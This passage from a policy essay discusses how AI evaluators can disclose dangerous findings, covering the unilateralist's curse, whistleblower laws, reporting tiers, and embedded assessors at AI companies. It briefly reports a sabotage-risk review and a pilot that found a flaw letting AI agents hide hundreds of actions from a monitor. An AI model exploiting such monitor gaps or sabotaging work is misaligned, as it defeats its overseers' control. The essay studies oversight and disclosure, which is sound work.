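1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

All ten can be well-meaning, and their errors can cancel out on average, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

One historical example in the paper resembles the researcher's position. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with starting the British bomb programme, though historians usually credit Frisch and Peierls.

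Their first remedy is for the group to share its evidence and reasoning, but when the evidence itself is dangerous, sharing it is a kind of disclosure. Someone who can't consult the others can correct her own estimate instead. Her choice matters only if everyone else stays silent, so she should assume she is the most optimistic person in the group. In one of their examples, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, she should act only if she estimates the value at more than 0.54 when two people could act, and more than 1 when four could.

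She can also keep her opinion but defer to the group. She can do this by following an existing law or institution, by holding a majority vote or, if she can't contact the others, by imagining how they would vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines. In the example with ten people, the chance that six or more wrongly vote to disclose is about one in 7,000. The true risk would be higher, because people who have read the same briefing tend to make the same mistake.

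*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse applies only to people who follow their first impression. In its model, each person judges correctly 75% of the time and starts out thinking disclosure is as likely to be good as bad. With fifteen people, a harmful finding gets out 99% of the time if each follows their own judgement. If they all allow for what the others' silence implies, the figure falls to 43%, but they also fail to disclose a useful finding 18% of the time. A majority vote is more reliable than this private reasoning, making either mistake less than 2% of the time.

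The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, who had to stay in the underworld because one giantess refused to weep for him. If five people must approve a useful report, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that it will be blocked. Evaluators often need several approvals like this. The developer's lawyers, its security staff and a government agency may all have to clear a finding before anyone outside hears it, and each may be unaware that the others would have agreed to release it.

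So the curse isn't a general argument for silence. Bostrom and colleagues admit that mavericks have often done good, and that following their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. But they add that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have backed Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, such as loyalty to friends and fear of losing a job, and that another reason to defer would mainly slow progress.

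Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, takes a position between them. He observes that institutions often correct individual errors without anyone thinking about the curse. A chemist can propose a promising drug that may have side effects because later trials are designed to find them. The curse matters most where such checks are missing, which he associates with rare catastrophes, weak regulation and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three. For the researcher, much depends on whether she can correct a mistake. If she cites a misleading success rate, a committee can later revise the rule it based on that figure, but nobody can take back attack code once it is released.

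### Asking people who don't know the secret

A participant can ask for a second opinion on the kind of disclosure without revealing the finding. In 2023 a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, consulted 47 senior people who worked full-time on reducing that risk before she offered grants for better measurement of what language models can do. She expected the work to speed up AI somewhat but to do more good than harm, and she wanted to check whether she was about to fall victim to the unilateralist's curse.

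Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Eleven of them said their first instinct was to feel torn, so they were less comfortable than a reader might assume from those totals. One who had no idea worried that tests would give a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding when tests revealed a danger.

The people who didn't reply can't have changed the majority, because 25 is more than half of 47. Her selection of people is a bigger problem. Although she tried to include different schools of thought, everyone she asked already worked in one small field. She also influenced much of its funding, her email began by saying what she wanted to do, and the replies weren't anonymous. One reader argued that an independent party should have run the survey. The question was also about a funding programme, so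 the result is weak evidence about whether to quote one alarming score to a committee.

### Deferring to other people's fears

People who share secrets about AI also need a rule for findings they have heard from someone else. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* proposes that if someone tells you something they consider dangerous to spread, you should keep it to yourself even if you think the fear is absurd. (An "exfohazard" is information that is harmless for one person to know but dangerous if many do.) If everyone passed on whatever they thought harmless, the truly dangerous secrets would leak too, or people would stop confiding in anyone who disagreed with them.

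The duty lasts only until you would have learned the fact in some other way. If you would have found it yourself in a week, the person who told you can ask for at most a week's silence. This is the same principle as counting only the time brought forward, and it has the same weakness, because nobody knows exactly when they would have discovered something. Under this rule, only the person who told you can impose silence.

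Some people in biosecurity complain that when a whole field defers in this way, newcomers can't learn why a topic is judged too dangerous to discuss, because nobody will explain. Even senior specialists disagree about those judgements. Newcomers end up repeating a short list of approved ideas, such as stockpiling protective equipment against an engineered pandemic. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and they last about five years. To justify that expense, an advocate has to say what kind of pathogen would make ordinary masks inadequate, which she thinks she mustn't discuss. Officials then have to take the argument on trust, and some become suspicious. One professor who sympathised with the field couldn't see how people in it expected to solve the problem without talking about it.

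The complaint is justified, but publishing the dangerous details isn't the only way to address it. Another biosecurity researcher has argued that few people can act on a given biological risk, so telling only them achieves most of the benefit of telling everyone. That works when the person to tell is the scientist running a dangerous experiment, but less well for a $40 billion budget, which needs support from people who won't be briefed.

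The two positions are easier to reconcile if listeners defer to the speaker about what to repeat but not about what to believe. A listener can keep a finding secret and still tell the speaker that the argument is weak. An official who isn't allowed to see the evidence is entitled to give it less weight, even if the speaker's reasons for withholding it are sincere.

### Interests

Each estimate of benefit or risk is a guess, and people tend to guess in their own favour. A developer that wants lighter rules has a reason to judge disclosure too dangerous when a result is alarming and safe when it is reassuring. One about to sell shares may be glad to look powerful. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning share offerings while some of their own staff urged executives to pause development.

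A company's lobbying may also conflict with its warnings. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says that Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a model only by proving to one particular court that the risk is imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic may want protection against arbitrary orders, and Wiblin is an open critic, but a legislator who hears the company's warnings should also read its draft.

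Evaluators also have interests that could bias how they present a finding. They might play it down because they need developers to give them access, or play it up because they need funders to believe that testing matters. The researcher can check herself for this bias by asking whether she would mention the result if it had come out the other way.

California now forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that cites only the true findings that suit it may be harder to catch.

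### What contracts forbid and the law protects

The researcher has probably also signed a confidentiality agreement. If she breaks it, her employer may lose access to the models it exists to test, and the next dangerous model might then go untested. She should weigh that risk too.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements barred them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave little help because they cover illegal acts, and many of the risks didn't yet involve breaking the law. According to Whistleblower Network News, the letter followed the discovery that OpenAI had used restrictive non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI says it has since reversed the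 policy, according to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*.

The signatories asked companies to do four things:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff raise concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not punish staff who make confidential information public after other routes have failed.

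The letter's signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous route first, once one exists. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets that would let another organisation copy a system from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. That distinction is useful for a witness, but it protects the company's advantage rather than the public. For example, a success rate of nine in ten reveals almost nothing about how to copy a model, but it could still encourage an attacker. The letter doesn't address this danger.

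Legislators have since met some of these demands. *California SB 53* (2025) bars developers from silencing or punishing employees responsible for managing the gravest safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The danger must come from a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature after considering the risks to security. An employee's finding can therefore reach lawmakers without appearing in a transcript.

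This protection doesn't cover the researcher herself. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, the law covers neither contractors nor organisations that evaluate models. The penalty for retaliation is also only $10,000, although an employee can sue for more. LawAI adds that an attack a model carries out on a person's orders doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, however large, so her finding might not have qualified anyway. A different part of the law may help her more, because it requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If her official works in California, another department may already have the finding.

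European law covers more people. Anyone with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI, which advises AI whistleblowers, says this includes contractors and suppliers. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that legal protection against retaliation has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. AIWI says this protection depends on having a contract under EU law.

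The United States has no federal equivalent yet. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would protect employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report dangers to public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes another bill before Congress that would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

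A recent case shows how much the missing protection matters. That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. According to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, but it didn't say what the information was. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, cited the dismissals in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) as evidence against leaving the companies to regulate themselves. Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the three gave a warning that the public needed or details that could have helped an attacker. Either way, their former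 colleagues now have a strong reason to keep quiet, which makes wrongful silence a bigger worry inside the companies than the curse.

### Who should have the last word

The developer knows best which details would help an attacker, so it should have a strong say over whether methods and working materials are shared. But it also has the most to lose if officials learn about the other findings, so it should not be able to stop a government from hearing that an internal model far outperforms public ones. The researcher shouldn't decide alone either, even with good motives, because other people could disclose the same finding, and if each of them decides alone, one person's misjudgment is enough to release it.

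A few people who already know the finding could sensibly decide by majority whether to share the first three levels of detail with officials who can act on them. At least one of them should have nothing to gain from either outcome. Their discussion wouldn't spread the finding, and no one person could force or block disclosure. Reporting tiers agreed in advance, like those the Frontier Model Forum has drafted, could spare them many of these decisions. Disclosing methods and working materials can't be undone, so one serious objection should be enough to keep them from anyone who doesn't need them to fix the problem.

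The group has to decide before the meeting, when it has seen the draft rule but doesn't yet know what the official will ask. If the researcher waits for his question and then asks for time to consult her colleagues, she reveals that there is something to consult them about.

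## How can a finding be conveyed without its dangerous part?

Once a group has decided to share a finding, wording it is easier if the group has already sorted what it knows by who can safely hear it. The leading AI companies have drafted a scheme for doing this with biological evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which divides 18 kinds of information into three tiers. Eight of these kinds, listed in the last column below, may change tier depending on the result.

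| Tier | Who receives it | What normally belongs there | What belongs there unless the result is too sensitive, or harmless enough to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific domain, outline of methods, methods and results of public benchmarks, participants' backgrounds, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Methods in depth | Full accounts of who might do harm and how, detailed analysis of results, outline of elicitation techniques |
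| Private | The developer and others who must act on it, such as security agencies | Training data, private test sets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The public tier covers roughly the first three levels of detail and an outline of the fourth. It includes the human baseline, which the Forum thinks is unlikely to add to the risk, so a speaker who has measured one has little reason to leave it out. A specific weakness stays private until the developer fixes it or a set time passes, such as 12 months, but evaluators may tell trusted networks that a weakness exists without naming the model or the method.

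Information that is usually shared but must now be withheld is the hardest to handle, because its sudden absence can reveal the finding, as happened when physicists stopped publishing on fission. An evaluator who names the model in nine reports but not in the tenth may reveal that the tenth contains a dangerous result.

The Forum also recommends naming models that are already on sale, even when the result is sensitive, so that outside experts can help. But elsewhere it recommends withholding the name of any such model with an exploitable weakness that could greatly increase biological risk. GAO's auditors took a middle course by naming the four chatbots they tested without saying which results came from which.

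### Why reassurance needs more evidence

The companies' experts disagreed most clearly about elicitation. Many wanted evaluators to publish their techniques, which help others interpret a score and repeat the test. But the techniques could also help a criminal get more out of a model, and the Forum found too little agreement to make them public. It suggests publishing the number of hours testers spent, or a general principle such as giving the model tools, and keeping the rest within trusted networks. Knowing that testers spent two hundred hours and gave the model tools would help a legislator judge whether a low score reflects a weak model or an inadequate test, and an attacker would learn very little from it.

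Some experts argued that evaluators should disclose more when they say that a model lacks a dangerous capability than when they say that it has one. They reasoned that outsiders need details to check a reassuring claim, and that publishing those details is less dangerous if the testers found no capability to misuse. When a model crosses a danger threshold, evaluators might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

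Simple arithmetic supports them. One success shows that a model can do something, but a few failures don't show that it can't. If a model fails ten independent runs in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 5%

Bringing that limit down to 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, and even then the result would apply only to the techniques the testers used. Anyone told that a model is safe therefore needs to know how many times and how hard the testers tried, and whether they had switched off the safeguards.

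If the rule makes developers disclose more to reassure people than to alarm them, some will keep reassuring results to themselves, and officials may then restrict harmless research. The test questions could help someone misuse a different model, so private test sets should stay private even when the tested model fails.

The official who defended the exemption said that internal models were probably no more capable than public ones. The researcher can ask him what tests support that claim, and point out that he has none, without disclosing her own result.

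### Secrecy with a review date

The companies' scheme doesn't settle who approves a restriction or how anyone can challenge it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for this, along with a ladder of four kinds of release:

- **L0, public:** code, evaluation methods, overall results and any data the law allows.
- **L1, public with redactions:** the same material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and with a recorded reason for each omission.
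- **L2, controlled access:** sensitive material for vetted outsiders who agree to conditions.
- **L3, delayed release:** a public notice that the material exists and why it is restricted, with the material to follow when the risk falls.

Navaie compares this to the drug industry, where companies publish their trial plans and the side effects they find, but not how to make the drug. Navaie requires anyone who wants secrecy to justify it, whereas the Forum recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm.

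A committee would decide each case. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the field. The members would have to record who could misuse the material, how likely and serious misuse would be, whether redaction or controlled access would help, which level applies, and when to reconsider. Leaving out any of these would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The members would sign a public log, and anyone could appeal to a second committee with at least half its members new to the case.

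The log makes it harder to hide an embarrassing result behind a claim of danger. But rivals can also learn from it, as they can from Google's proof, that a secret exists and who knows it. Navaie thinks that publishing a restriction's existence and basic rationale doesn't defeat the restriction. This is less true for a new attack on encryption than for a routine test set. Logging every evaluation, including the harmless ones, would reduce the problem. The procedure is also untried, since the paper's own trial tested a system for scoring research papers, not the committees.

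The researcher's group could adopt only the review date. For instance, it might agree to reconsider the prompts and transcripts in six months, or as soon as a commercially available model passes the same test.

### What governments pass to their partners

In 2024 several countries' AI safety institutes formed an international network and promised to share research and test results "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tried to make that more precise for the UK and US institutes, the two in countries with leading developers. Under this proposal, they would ask whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. They would share it with the network only if both answers were no, though they might still tell a trusted ally about information they withheld.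 They would decide unclear cases individually.

By this test, the institutes should freely share testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute. They should think harder before sharing detailed test methods, forecasts and results for models already on the market. They should normally withhold results for unreleased models and detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies, though they might give a partner a less detailed version of such a report.

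Thurnherr worries that companies will stop cooperating with an institute that passes on their secrets, and that each new recipient makes a leak more likely. These are good reasons for caution. But a test result becomes easier to share once the developer releases the model, and models that companies use only internally may never be released. Partner governments would then receive good tools for testing products they can already buy, but no information about internal models, which they can't examine themselves.

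The proposal also starts from the interests of Britain and the United States. A smaller country might object that it faces the same cyberattacks and needs the same warning. Thurnherr expected the framework to need frequent revision, and the American institute has since become CAISI, which no longer publishes its findings.

### Someone who has seen the evidence

All these schemes leave some listeners with a conclusion they can't check. Someone who has examined the withheld evidence can help by attesting that the public account of it is fair. A zero-knowledge proof can serve a similar purpose for claims that a program can test, although Google's first checking program could be fooled. Most findings about AI also require a person's judgement, for example about whether a test was realistic.

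The outside panel that assessed Anthropic's lattice papers showed how useful independent checks can be, but they are uncommon in AI safety research. In a pilot sample of ten papers on keeping AI systems under control, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

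In March 2026, METR received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed the evidence and discussed the redactions in the public version. In its later report on four companies' internal models, METR stated that, except where the text said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can use that statement to judge how much the redactions matter without seeing the redacted material. However, they don't have a complete record of what was removed, because some supporting context was left out without a public note of each omission.

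The public learned less from a pilot at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one person to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. The two evaluators found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The company said it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

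Keeping the details private until OpenAI had fixed the flaws was sensible. Preventing the evaluators from disclosing redactions was harder to justify, because the fact that something important was left out can be disclosed without helping an attacker. Without that disclosure, readers can't tell a complete summary from one with its main finding removed.

### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 both companies turned such visits into longer arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents them as a partial substitute for publication. Outsiders see material the company can't safely release, then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

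Six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. According to CNA, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

These terms came from hard bargaining. Sources cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what such evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

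OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and Mowshowitz sets out several of them:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something its employees told Apollo, Apollo may publish the fact that it refused.
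- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour, and can't give the public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

Apollo's right to report a refusal is valuable because it lets readers know where the evidence stops. Transluce's restriction covers the kind of finding needed by the official the researcher is talking to.

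Critics say these arrangements fall well short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for such assessments yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

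A company can get public credit for this kind of access before anyone has found anything. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) compare four ways of reporting an assessment in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*: no disclosure, a statement that it took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They warn that a statement alone could create a false sense of security if people take it as evidence that the company's practices are adequate. A contract that lets the developer block publication but requires it to disclose that the assessment took place can have the same effect, because the public would hear about the assessment without learning that the result was unfavourable.

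Four independent organisations are examining OpenAI's models. If an OpenAI witness tells a committee this, a legislator may conclude that the organisations have approved the models. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The committee should ask what each organisation is examining, what it isn't allowed to see, and whether it has reached any conclusions.

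Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions and a statement of whether the redactions affect the conclusions. They also propose an agreed route to government, which would let an evaluator send a largely unredacted report to an official body if a developer left a very serious problem unresolved. This would suit the researcher better than improvising an answer in a meeting. But most of these assessments are voluntary for now, and developers may be less willing to invite evaluators who can report them.

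### Repair first, then publish

Biology offers a good example of reporting a problem while withholding the method. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for genes resembling those of known toxins and viruses. A team led by Microsoft suspected that AI tools for designing proteins could evade this screening. Such a tool can rewrite much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, so the gene for the new version may no longer resemble the original.

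*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, Science, October 2025) describes a test of screening software, done entirely on a computer. The team used freely available tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants, and the software missed many of them. They made none of the proteins, so nobody knew how many would work.

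The team told the makers of the screening software in confidence and spent about ten months helping them improve it. Afterwards the software caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team published the vulnerability, the general approach and the overall results only after these improvements. They gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit in Geneva, which checks who applicants are and why they want the material. The material is divided by how hazardous it is, and applicants must accept legal conditions and receive only the portion their work requires.

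Readers therefore got the first three levels of detail and an outline of the fourth, while vetted specialists could get the rest. The arrangement also lets scientists check the work, which they couldn't do if the authors had deleted the dangerous parts. Its main weakness, as with the nerve-agent experiment, is that a specialist needs little more than the central idea. A capable biologist could repeat much of the work with the free design tools, without applying for access, and the improved software still misses about 3% of the most worrying variants.

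This approach worked because a few software makers could fix the flaw for many DNA suppliers at once. Nobody could do that for the encryption weaknesses or for the hacking skill that the researcher measured.

### What the law sends to the authorities

Laws now specify some of what developers must disclose. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

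Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. But they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing and roughly why, which OpenAI's summer evaluators could not promise.

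Under the European Union's rules, the regulator gets more information about AI models than the public does. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Those who sign send the AI Office their safety framework and, before putting a model on the market, a report on its risks and test results. They publish summaries only when these are necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. They must make a first report of a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

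Neither system guarantees that the researcher's finding will reach her official. As with the US-China channel, a test that harmed nobody doesn't count as an incident. The European report is due when a model goes on the market, and an internal model may never be sold. The remaining route is the confidential summaries of internal risks that California collects.

The published documents can also be too vague to help much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Many companies promised to take important steps only "as appropriate", so outsiders could not predict what they would do.

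Illinois has gone further on attestation by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its law, Charnock and colleagues note. The European code also calls for outside evaluators and promises them "appropriate" access, but doesn't define "appropriate". In their earlier paper, Charnock and colleagues proposed that access should range from questioning the model, for a minor update, to full access to its inner workings, for a major advance.

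### One finding in three settings

Suppose the researcher's group has agreed to share her finding, and that the developer has consented or the law lets her report it. At a public hearing she could say:

> "A model that its developer uses only internally broke into a simulated company network in a test with no human defenders. The best model sold to the public failed the same test. The draft rule would not require anyone to report a model like the internal one."

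The statement lets a legislator see that the assumption behind the exemption is wrong and ask developers for a confidential briefing. It leaves out the success rate, the developer, the cost and the method. The exemption is mistaken whether the model succeeds 70% or 90% of the time, so the argument loses little without the figure. The test conditions come first because reporters tend to cut caveats from the end of a sentence. The statement uses "failed" rather than "can't" for the public model because ten failures don't prove that the model is unable to do the task.

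This version still tells rivals that the capability exists. If that seemed too risky, she could instead cite AISI's published test, in which new models succeeded where an older one had failed, to argue that a developer's next internal model could be far ahead of anything it sells. This gives a reason to oppose the exemption without revealing that she knows of such a model. But it is an inference, and the official could reply that nobody has shown him a case.

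At a closed expert meeting she would first ask the chair to put the discussion off the record, because the Chatham House Rule would let everyone repeat her figures. Then she could say:

> "The internal model succeeded in nine of ten runs, and the best public model in none. We switched off the safeguards on both, gave them the same tools and spent about 200 hours on each. Ten runs are too few to estimate exact rates. An outside reviewer has read the transcripts and agrees with our count."

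The official can use this to redraft the clause, for example by requiring developers to report any internal model that clearly outperforms public ones at attacking networks. The other experts can question whether the test was fair. They don't learn which tools she used, what kind of weakness the model exploited or who built it, although some may guess the developer.

She would give the fullest version in writing to a government office that can act on it, such as one with authority over the developer or responsibility for defending networks:

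> "The attached note names the developer and model version, and describes the test, the tools and the kind of weakness the model exploited. Your technical staff can read the transcripts on our premises. We have told the developer that we are sending you this. We will review the withheld material in six months, or sooner if a public model passes the test."

The office can ask the developer how it protects the model from theft, warn the owners of vulnerable networks and design its own test. It doesn't receive the prompts or the attack code because it doesn't need them for any of this. If engineers later needed the code to repair a particular system, she could give it only to them.

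She should write this version first and cut it down to make the other two. Some officials will hear more than one version, and if the versions conflict about what the model did, those officials will have reason to doubt all three.
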